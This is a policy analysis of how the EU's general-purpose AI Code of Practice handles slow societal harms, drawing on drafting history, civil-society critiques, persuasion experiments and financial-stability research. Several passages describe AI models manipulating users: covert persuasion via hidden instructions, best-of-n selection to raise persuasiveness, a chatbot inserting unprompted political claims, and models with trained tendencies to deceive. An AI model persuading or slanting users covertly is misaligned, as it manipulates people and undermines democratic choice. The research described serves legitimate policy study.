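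The Model Report must then set out the scenarios' results, the risk estimate, all relevant evaluation results and the reasons for accepting the risk. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five answers about rents would reveal almost nothing about a lean that takes roughly 780 to detect. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but it first needs a reason to want one.

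### Provisions that suit sudden harms better

The Code relaxes some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". Under Appendix 2, a signatory may compare a new model with a reference model, one risk at a time. The new model qualifies if:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that don't raise the risk materially;
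- there are no known differences, and no other reasonable grounds, that suggest a material increase in the risk.

The signatory can then do without independent external evaluations for that risk.

Suppose the company replaces its model with a cheaper one that has the same slant and slightly lower benchmark scores. The lower cost lets it offer the assistant for free, and the audience grows from 4 million to 40 million. The benchmarks show no increase in risk, although ten times as many people now read slanted answers. The company should notice this under the condition about "other reasonable grounds", but that condition relies on the company's own judgement, whereas somebody else can check a benchmark score.

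A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference model, even though it never went through the Code's procedure. The signatory must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If nobody checked the older model for political slant, the signatory may have no such grounds, and any slant it has could become the baseline for the new model.

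Incident reporting under Commitment 9 also suits sudden harms better than slow ones. A report must give the start and end dates of the incident, the harm, the people affected and the chain of events behind it. Approximate dates are acceptable and the victim can be a group, so a signatory could use the format to report a slow harm that met the Act's definition of a serious incident. The deadlines would be harder to apply. Depending on the type of harm, a signatory has between two and 15 days to report after it becomes aware that its model was involved. With a gradual drift in opinion, it may never be clear when the signatory became aware.

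### Provisions that help with slow effects

Audience size matters in several parts of the Code. Appendix 1.3 lists the numbers of business users and end-users, including people who use the model through another product, among the possible sources of systemic risk. It also lists the vulnerability of the social environment and interactions with other AI models. These interactions are relevant if several assistants are biased in the same direction.

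The Code's glossary generally defines "model", for risk assessment, as all the versions that together make up the risk, including widely used ones. A company with 40 million users therefore can't divide them among five versions and call each version's effect negligible.

In one of the recitals, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess completely because the data are missing or poor. They also agree that they should extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. For example, a company whose assistant has 10 million users and is growing quickly should consider what would happen at 40 million. The recital helps when the size of an effect is uncertain, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

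Signatories must also revisit their conclusions. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code gives a material change in the model's use as one example. For its most capable models, the signatory must send the AI Office an update at least every six months. Each of these updates requires repeating the full procedure, so the signatory would normally reconsider risks it had previously dropped.

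The six-monthly update isn't necessary if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its set-up allows it to do, such as using tools) have stayed the same. The number of users doesn't clearly belong to any of these. If that number doubled while the model stayed the same, the rule on changed use might be the only reason the company had to repeat the procedure, and that rule would apply only if the company thought the change undermined its earlier reasoning.

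### How the list of mandatory risks changed

The Code's independent chairs produced three drafts before the final text. Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control were on the main list throughout, with small changes in name. The other entries changed more:

| Entry | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
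| Manipulation | Large-scale persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Discrimination | Large-scale discrimination | Large-scale, illegal discrimination | Not on the main list | Not on the main list |
| Automated AI research | Separate entry | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |

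The main list went from six entries to four. Automated AI research became part of another entry, and discrimination was removed, along with part of what the entry on persuasion had covered.

The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the first draft's six types of risk as a taxonomy that providers had to base their assessments on. *EU's draft AI Code*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gives election interference, loss of trust in the media and "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge" as examples of the persuasion risk. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq, *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also mentions trust in the media and oversimplified knowledge. Homogenisation is very similar to the narrowed debate about rents, and it can happen without anyone running a campaign.

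### Objections to the first draft

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, argued in *EU AI Act* (2024) that the draft's list almost entirely left out the most likely source of systemic harm, unintentional damage from immature or inappropriate commercial products used on an unprecedented scale. Three of the six categories relied mainly on malicious users. Hugging Face suspected that the drafters had chosen topics that large developers already covered in their safety policies because those companies would find them easier to accept.

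This supports including harms from ordinary use, and one of Hugging Face's examples was bias that compounds when several services rely on the same model. But Hugging Face also criticised the persuasion category, because it considered persuasion too dependent on context to evaluate or mitigate meaningfully at the level of the model. It wanted independent researchers to study systemic risks, with developers supplying information and applying the results. Under that approach, the assistant's company would have to share data about its users and its model, but wouldn't be the main judge of its own influence on politics. Hugging Face had an interest in the outcome too, since it was arguing for lighter burdens on smaller developers.

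The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wanted a broader entry on discrimination. CDT (2024) called the term "large-scale" unnecessary because the Act already recognises that wide use is part of what makes general-purpose models risky. It feared that the term would lead providers to give less priority to discrimination against small minorities. Any test based on total numbers, including the sum of changed minds in the rent-cap example, can overlook harm to small groups in this way. A serious harm to 5,000 people can have little effect on an average across 40 million users.

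### A narrower second draft

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept discrimination as a risk but limited it to illegal discrimination resulting from a model's own tendencies. It now tied the risk of manipulation to high-impact capabilities such as persuasion. It still mentioned "harmful distortions of public discourse, knowledge and behaviour", but as the result of coordinated and sophisticated campaigns. The draft no longer included homogenisation or loss of trust in the media among its examples.

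Signatories would also have committed to considering a second list when they looked for additional risks. The list included large-scale effects on democratic processes, economic stability and human agency, as well as single points of failure that arise when a whole system relies on a small number of models.

The chairs said they chose the main risks based on the Act's definition and features such as speed. They also considered whether major international reports recognised the risk, whether providers could meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work had shown that at least part of it could be measured. These conditions are sensible for a duty that companies must fulfil within months, but they favour risks for which tests already exist. If nobody has measured an assistant's slow influence on opinion, that risk stays off the list, and companies have less reason to develop a way to measure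 it.

The draft let signatories define risk tiers more flexibly than the final Code does. They could use "expected scale and type of use", among other criteria, so a company could have set a tier for a slanted model with more than 20 million users. In the final Code, every tier must refer to capabilities.

### The third draft and its critics

In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved discrimination from the main list to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", alongside risks to democratic processes, financial stability, privacy and freedom of expression. Signatories still had to select such a risk if it was specific to their model's high-impact capabilities and they could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it as a systemic risk.

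The chairs explained that they had "sharpened" the main list to focus on risks specific to those capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act or other laws, including the DSA and the EU's data-protection law, dealt with them better. That is reasonable for a biased hiring tool, which the Act regulates as a high-risk system. It works less well for the slanted assistant, which has too few users to fall under the DSA's duties on the largest platforms and may not misuse personal data.

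The chairs' comments on forecasting help explain the focus on capabilities. Signatories had to estimate when their models would reach certain risk tiers, and the chairs limited this duty to dangerous capabilities after feedback that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. They also deleted a measure on documenting numbers of business users and end-users, reasoning that the Act didn't require it and that companies selling access to their models probably kept such figures anyway. The final Measure 10.1 doesn't list user numbers either, although any estimate of a societal-scale effect has to start from them.

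Civil society groups objected strongly to the third draft. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes fundamental rights, and that recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, The Future Society and other organisations then wrote to Commission Vice-President Virkkunen in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*. They argued that the draft replaced an investigation of risks with an optional selection by the companies.

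The word "optional" was a little too strong, because a signatory had to select any further systemic risk it could reasonably foresee. But the signatory itself would have judged what was foreseeable, and the phrase "potential consideration" gave it little reason to look closely.

The letter also answered three arguments for the draft:

- Some had defended the shorter list as an easier way to comply, since many companies already had similar safety policies. The signatories replied that nearly all of those policies failed to address human rights in a meaningful way.
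- Others held that risks to rights arise mostly in finished products. The signatories answered that such risks also depend on how companies train and fine-tune their models, and that other firms' duties don't cancel the provider's own.
- They rejected the view that systemic risks must result from high-impact capabilities, relying on recitals 110 and 111, Article 51 and the negotiators' letter of March 2025.

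The second reply is convincing for a lean that comes from training data, since a school or publisher that builds on the model may have no way to find its cause. The third reply, like the negotiators' letter, doesn't address the word "specific" in the definition.

Most of the letter concerned discrimination, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The passage closest to the rent-cap lean was a quotation from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI. The International AI Safety Report includes model outputs that are "biased against certain groups of people or certain opinions" among the well-established harms.

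The third draft included a safeguard against relying too heavily on its list. In the preamble, published by the European Commission, signatories recognised that they would still be responsible for assessing and mitigating systemic risks where the Code had gaps.

### What the final Code restored

The final text kept the same four risks on the main list and did not restore the mandatory assessment of discrimination that critics wanted, but it did make the process for other risks stricter. The third draft required signatories to look further only where another systemic risk was reasonably foreseeable. Now they must compile a list from all five types of risk and describe in the Model Report how they did so.

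The list of examples also gained public mental health and concentration of power, and the broader "economic security" replaced "financial system stability". The entry on harmful manipulation again mentioned democratic processes, which the March version had left out.

The final Code added "reach-dependent" as a contributing characteristic of systemic risk, which was probably the most useful addition for effects that add up across users. The third draft's list of what makes a risk systemic had included speed and asymmetric impact but not reach. Signatories must now consider whether a risk grows as a model reaches more people, even if they then exclude the risk because weaker models also pose it.

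In their letter, the civil society groups warned that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a provider had itself identified, and that objection still applies. The final Code requires independent evaluations, and free access to the model for outside evaluators, for each systemic risk the signatory identifies. If the company filters out political slant, it doesn't have to invite anyone to test for it. Researchers could still question the public assistant, but the Code would give them no right to the special access that evaluators receive, such as to a version with fewer safeguards.

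## How much of the risk to democracy does "harmful manipulation" cover?

Signatories can exclude the risks to democracy that they identify themselves, but they must always assess harmful manipulation. The more that category covers, the less the protection of democracy depends on each company's judgement.

### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes the risk of harmful manipulation as "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting a large number of people or a few powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. The risk includes "significantly enhancing capabilities" for these methods, particularly in multi-turn conversations and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. The entry adds that such capabilities could undermine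 democratic processes.

"Strategic" and "targeting" both suggest somebody with an aim, and "enabling" suggests that this is usually an outsider using the model, such as a political campaign or a foreign government. The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks expressly covers accidents as well as attacks, but the entry on manipulation doesn't mention accidents. The person with the aim need not be malicious, because the manipulation entry doesn't mention "malicious actors" either, while the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear entry and the one on cyber offence both do.

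That person could also work for the provider, since the Code's glossary defines "use" of a model to include use by the signatory. If the company behind the slanted assistant had told it to favour rent caps, the company would have a strategy aimed at 40 million people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Behaviour like this would clearly fall under the entry if somebody had ordered it, but less clearly if it came from a fault.

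A model's own tendencies can probably count too. Appendix 1.3 lists a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", such as by manipulating or deceiving, among the possible sources of systemic risk, and the Code takes those sources into account in its four specified risks. If a model learned in training to steer users towards some outcome and adapted its arguments to each user, its behaviour would be strategic even if no human had intended it. But an assistant that puts the case for rent caps first out of habit isn't pursuing a goal, so the harmful manipulation entry most likely doesn't cover its slant.

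The best argument for including the lean is that signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and a distorted referendum is equally harmful whether or not anyone planned the distortion. "Strategic" could also mean "important to society", as in "strategic industries", but that reading is strained because "targeting" appears in the same sentence.

"Distortion" is also hard to interpret. The entry lists persuasion separately from deception, yet persuading people with true and relevant arguments is ordinary politics. A company could argue that an accurate but one-sided answer does not distort anything.

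The phrase about enhancing capabilities is more useful for accidental slant, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A signatory has to examine how persuasive its model is, even if nobody has yet used it to campaign. A company that has done this properly should know something about how strongly readers respond to slanted output.

### Errors, weaker media and other gaps

Suppose an assistant gives thousands of people the wrong deadline for registering to vote because its training data is out of date. Anthropic warns that its model Claude doesn't automatically know about recent events and can make mistakes. Before the 2026 US midterms, the company used more than 600 prompts to check whether its models searched the web when asked about elections. A wrong deadline could keep people from voting, but it involves no strategy or target, so it would count as harmful manipulation only if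 a campaign used the model to spread the false date on purpose. Otherwise it belongs with "false content", one of the examples signatories must draw on when they look for further risks, and they may then filter it out.

Damage to the news media fits the "harmful manipulation" entry even less well. If people read an assistant's summary of a council meeting instead of the local newspaper's report, the paper may lose the income that pays for its reporter. Voters would then know less about their council, even though nobody had distorted their beliefs.

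The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, considers the entry too vague. In the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), it asked for the Code to name concrete threats:

- personalised advertisements, deepfakes and synthetic phone calls that discourage people from voting or sway their choice;
- invented news about candidates or voting procedures;
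- forged election records;
- erosion of civic discourse, as models amplify social biases and marginalise some voices;
- undisclosed use of AI by public administrations.

The first three usually involve someone who intends to deceive or sway voters, so the entry arguably covers them already. Naming them would still help, because the AI Office could then check whether a company had considered each one. The last two can happen without any manipulator. The group also proposed a separate category for "civic discourse and electoral processes", modelled on the DSA. This would address the effects of ordinary use better than a longer list of manipulation techniques would.

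The group wrote that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation, but Appendix 1.1 also names democratic processes among its examples. The group was right, however, that the rest of the AI Act offers little further protection, because the Act's high-risk category for elections covers only AI systems "intended" to influence votes, which would normally exclude a general-purpose assistant.

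### How persuasive is a conversation with AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment on political persuasion by AI. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points in about nine minutes. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

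The study also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

- **Scale:** ten times more training computation added about 1.6 points.
- **Post-training**, the further training that shapes how a finished model answers: two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.
- **Personalisation:** giving the model information about the participant added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point.
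- **Factual claims:** telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

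Studies have reached different results on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in the United States that interactive and personalised messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiment had a similar result for personalisation, but GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in dialogue than in a 200-word text. The result for dialogue deserves considerable weight because the experiment was very large.

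These findings raise doubts about the Act's focus on frontier models. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Hacker and colleagues ask why large-scale manipulation should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. This result makes their question harder to answer, because the developer of a small but very persuasive model would usually have no duty to assess manipulation.

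A study in *Nature*, also from December 2025, tested persuasion during election campaigns. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned participants a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates, and participants knew it would try to persuade them. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that among about 2,300 Americans, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, although a co-author quoted by Polskie Radio put the figure at 2.3.

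In studies of AI chatbots' influence on voters, opposition voters among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles shifted by about 10 points. About one in ten participants in those two countries reported that their voting intention had changed, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. A third of the effect in the United States remained after a month.

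### Actions and lasting effects

Follow-up experiments in 2026 measured what people do and how long the effects last. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

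The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. In an election, a model might similarly raise turnout on one side without changing anyone's mind, and a provider that tested only for changes of opinion would miss this effect.

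*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people, including world-champion debaters, across 18,978 conversations. The AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points. Its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. Much of its persuasive strength therefore came from how much information it could deliver.

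When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From one conversation to an election

A 9-point effect on participants doesn't mean a 9-point swing in an election. The participants had agreed to take part, and most were paid. Most voters will never have such a conversation, and those who do will partly forget it before they vote. The average shift across all voters is roughly the effect on people reached, multiplied by the share of voters reached and the share of the effect that lasts until the vote.

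| Case | Effect on people reached | Voters reached | Effect remaining | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote about a month later | 3 points | 5% | 40% | 0.06 points |
| Vote about ten months later | 3 points | 5% | 14% | 0.02 points |
| Stronger persuasion, wider use | 10 points | 20% | 40% | 0.8 points |

The effects and the rates of fading are similar to those in the experiments, but the shares of voters reached are invented.

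If the 0.06 points in the first row are actual changes of vote, 120 people would switch sides in a city referendum with 200,000 voters. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 240 votes. That would decide only an extremely close referendum. The 0.8 points in the last row would change the margin by 3,200 votes, enough to matter in many more contests.

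A shift on an opinion scale doesn't always change a vote, though. Somebody whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will almost certainly still vote for the opponent. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the American chatbots seldom moved people enough to change their planned vote, but that they might tip elections where many voters are undecided. Effects can also cancel out if rival campaigns use equally persuasive models. The slanted assistant's effect isn't offset in this way unless a competitor's assistant is slanted the other way.

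The effects measured in single conversations probably also understate the danger, according to Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. In everyday life, people encounter AI continuously, in search engines and office software as well as chatbots, and may trust it more in those settings.

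### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues tested this in a 2026 field experiment. They built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the test began. One group then received a version with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when a conversation offered a natural opening.

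After eight weeks, this group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely views vary) relative to those of people with an unmodified assistant. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. On that measure, the hidden persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

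The effect was small partly because the topic rarely came up. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. People who encountered the arguments changed their views only slightly more than the group as a whole. The effect showed no sign of growing in weekly surveys, which counts against the idea that repeated small exposures add up. But the average user met the topic only two or three times, far less often than someone who relies on an assistant for years might.

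Unlike the assistant in this design, the slanted assistant answers people who have asked about rents, so it doesn't need to find a way to raise the subject. A smaller test within the same experiment is closer to this case. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that gave either a balanced account or a more positive one. The positive version moved views by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained after three weeks. A slanted answer to a user's own question may therefore have several times the effect of a hidden remark in a conversation about something else. But the participants had been told what to discuss, and the slant on rent caps is milder than an instruction to be positive.

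The effect assumed for the lean, one changed mind in 200, is a shift of half a percentage point and would be very hard to detect. In the hypothetical referendum on basic income, with 2,566 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hidden persuasion ran from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one, a range that includes both half a point and zero.

The Code stresses influence that people can't reasonably detect. In the experiment, hidden influence had a much weaker effect than a conversation that openly tried to persuade. Users still noticed the hidden influence to some extent, rating the assistant as slightly more biased and being less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade more openly to have a large effect, which would make it easier to catch. They caution that they changed only the assistant's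 instructions, and that a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

### How voters used chatbots in 2026

Data from the 2026 US midterm campaign suggest that few conversations with AI models are about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September, which found that about 0.51% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%, a category that would probably include a question about rent caps.

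*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, also puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations. It found that only 3% of these ended in advice or a recommendation, but the share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May.

These are shares of conversations, not of people, so they can't directly replace the 5% in the table. If half a percent of conversations are about politics, someone who has 200 conversations a year would average one about politics. But a few politically engaged users probably have most of the political conversations, and engaged people's views tend to be the hardest to change.

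*People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (Javaid, 2026) reports that voters used AI to research their ballots and even to decide whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the top two in the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a City Council member. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced to the general election.

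This would be hard to call manipulation, because the voter asked for tactical advice and the answer served her own goal. But if thousands of people had the same worry and received the same advice, Bass would gain votes at Raman's expense, even if nobody had a false belief or a hidden motive. A human adviser could give the same advice, but thousands of human advisers would probably not all give it.

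None of this usage data reveals how people actually voted, so it can't establish whether chatbots changed any result.

### A partial substitute for "democratic processes"

The "harmful manipulation" category reasonably covers deliberate attempts to sway voters, including attempts by a provider, and models that become much better at persuasion. It is too narrow to cover the risks to democratic processes as a whole, because accidental slant, wrong voting information, identical tactical advice and the decline of local news can all affect an election without anyone having a strategy. The Code still relies on each signatory to identify those risks and decide that they are systemic.

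Even for persuasion, the entry's focus on capabilities leaves out much of what determines the effect on an election. In the field experiment, the same kind of model had a large effect in one open conversation and almost none over eight weeks of ordinary use. A signatory that measured only the effect of the open conversation would overstate the risk from hidden remarks and still not know how many of its users ask political questions and receive a slanted answer. Signatories have a good reason to find out, because the Code requires them to estimate the severity of a risk, but the entry on manipulation doesn't expressly require that number.

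## Are effects on markets, jobs and economic power covered?

None of the four specified systemic risks concerns the economy as such. The European Commission's published Code mentions "economic security" and "concentration of power" only as examples, and a signatory may filter them out.

The Code doesn't define "economic security" or "concentration of power". "Economic security" could mean the stability of the economy, since it replaced "financial system stability" in the last draft. In EU trade policy it usually means not depending on foreign suppliers who could cut Europe off, and in everyday speech it means a steady income. So a banking crisis, the loss of a supplier and mass unemployment could all count. "Concentration of power" could mean that one developer comes to dominate a market, or that a small group uses a model to control a company or a state.

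Some economic risks clearly arise from the industry as a whole. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank warns that the share prices of AI companies depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. These companies are also taking on more debt, and circular financing makes the real demand for their products hard to gauge. A crash in their shares could badly damage the Union market, but no provider would discover that risk by assessing its model. By contrast, if a model's faulty output led 30 banks to misprice their loans, its provider could find and correct the fault.

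### Systemic risk in finance

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the stability of the EU's financial system as a whole. Hacker and colleagues quote its founding regulation, which defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. This definition mentions the market, as the AI Act's does, but it starts from the disruption of a system, whatever the cause, rather than from the capabilities of a class of models. A wave of bad mortgage lending could be a systemic risk under the ESRB regulation even if the lenders used only simple software.

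Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report from the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, trace financial systemic risk to five sources:

- **liquidity mismatches:** banks owe money that depositors can withdraw at once, but have lent it out for years;
- **common exposures:** the same shock would hurt many institutions;
- **interconnectedness:** one institution's losses spread to those it deals with;
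- **lack of substitutes:** very few suppliers provide a critical service;
- **leverage:** borrowing magnifies losses and forces firms to sell while prices are falling.

Cecchetti and colleagues matched these five sources to 11 features of today's AI. The difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five, while concentration among providers and the uniformity of models each contribute to four. They don't estimate how large any contribution is, and they call their list speculative.

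Supervisors can't find common exposures or connections between banks by examining one bank, so they compare data from many. An AI provider may know that 30 banks use its model, but not what those banks owe each other.

### Firms that act alike

Suppose 100 investment funds each estimate the value of a company, and each is typically wrong by 10%. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average of the 100 estimates is typically wrong by 1%. Suppose all the funds then start using the same model, which halves each fund's typical error to 5% but makes the errors correlated because they have a common source.

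The typical error of the average is *s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*), where *s* is each fund's typical error, *N* is the number of funds and *ρ* is the correlation between any two funds' errors. With a correlation of 0.25, the typical error of the average is now about 2.5%. The average has become less accurate even though every fund's own estimate has improved. The numbers in this example are invented. A benchmark of the model's accuracy would show only the improvement in individual estimates.

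When bad news changes the model's estimate, the funds may all sell at once. Prices fall, funds that have borrowed must sell more, and prices fall further. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that this kind of herding is older than AI, since risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks. Sudden crashes caused by automated trading have also done limited damage so far, because prices quickly recovered.

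The same mechanism can harm individuals, for example in lending. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a creditworthy applicant who tries all five has a one in 100,000 chance of being refused by every bank. If the banks share a model that wrongly refuses the same applicants each time, the chance is one in ten, although each bank's error rate is still 10%.

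Counting a model's users wouldn't reveal how many people its use affects. Fifty loan officers, for example, could use a model to decide a million applications. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and they exclude its use in critical settings such as financial systems from their study.

Herding isn't obviously specific to high-impact capabilities, because funds could also herd if they all used the same simple formula. Capability matters more when it changes how much firms delegate to AI. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, suggests in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that greater autonomy may make AI-driven market correlations more likely. If funds let a new model trade without human approval but hadn't trusted its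 predecessor to do so, the increase in risk comes largely from better capabilities.

Outages make a model unavailable for a few hours, so they provide a rough test of whether an effect comes from that model. Cheng, Lin and Zhao linked ChatGPT outages to trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices in a working paper cited by the FSB. This suggests that a single product can affect markets, but not that its users trade in the same direction. Outages are also too short to show what would happen if users switched to a rival model. If the rival was trained on similar data, much of any herding could continue, and the original model's provider could do little about it.

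### Dependence on a few suppliers

A bank might start using a model to check payments for fraud and later retire its old system. If many banks choose the same model, an outage, a cyberattack or an adverse court ruling could stop payments at all of them. Cecchetti and colleagues compare this dependence to reliance on the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update disabled millions of Windows devices, each of which had to be repaired by hand.

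Weistroffer (2026) examined AI use for the ECB in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the research found that firms relying on the same AI can be exposed to the same dangers, even if they use it for different purposes. For example, if a bank used a model for fraud checks and a fund used the same model for investment decisions, a failure in that model could affect both.

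UK financial firms have grown more dependent on outside AI suppliers, according to Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority surveys summarised by the FSB. Outside suppliers implemented 33% of the firms' AI applications in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of the providers that firms named, up from 18%. But firms rated only about 16% of the applications from outside suppliers as highly material, so most failures would probably have been only an inconvenience.

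An outage of a mediocre model can do as much damage as an outage of an excellent one, so this risk is hard to call specific to high-impact capabilities. The exception is a model that can do something its rivals can't, because its customers have nothing to switch to. That risk shrinks as rivals catch up. Firms can also reduce their dependence on a provider by using open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers.

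Disruption from the failure of a particular model is easy to attribute, but withdrawing the model would cause that disruption instead of removing it. A provider could do this by disabling its model because of a dangerous flaw, which is a good reason to include supplier failure in a risk assessment even if the provider's main concern is something else.

However, some failures start outside the model. In the UK survey, the top three cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. A bank that keeps a second model in reserve gains little protection from a cloud failure if both models run on the same cloud.

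The Code deals better with deliberate attacks. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned governments about the risks of frontier AI. The letter urged financial and technology companies to prepare for disruption that hits several firms at once, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). Every signatory must already assess whether its model could help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on banks, but this requirement doesn't cover accidental outages.

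### What financial supervisors can measure

In early 2025, the FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected some data on how widely financial firms use AI, but few collected data on whether AI makes markets move together. The FSB proposed indicators for both herding and dependence on suppliers:

| Effect | Proposed indicators | Main gaps |
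|---|---|---|
| Firms acting alike | Number of firms using each popular model or data source; statistical links between AI use and price movements; autonomy of models in important markets | No direct measure of how models interact, and no stress-test results |
| Dependence on suppliers | Number of critical services that rely on one provider; number of systemically important institutions that rely on outside AI for critical operations; cost and time needed to switch | Firms judge for themselves which services are critical, and authorities have little evidence on substitutes |

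The FSB found little empirical evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. This is only mildly reassuring, because the indicators for herding are all indirect and few authorities had looked for it. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. Definitions also differ, and some firms describe a model they bought and modified as their own, which hides their dependence on its supplier.

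Supervisors generally don't include AI companies in their surveys, although a provider could supply some of the missing numbers, such as how many banks pay for direct access to its model. It may know less about banks that use the model through another company's product.

### Displacement of workers

If a model learns to do most of a junior bookkeeper's work, employers hire fewer bookkeepers, and some who lose their jobs find worse-paid work or none. If this happens in enough occupations, more borrowers miss their loan payments and banks lose money. Cecchetti and colleagues describe this route from labour markets to financial instability, along with a rise in inequality and populism, but in autumn 2025 they considered it highly speculative.

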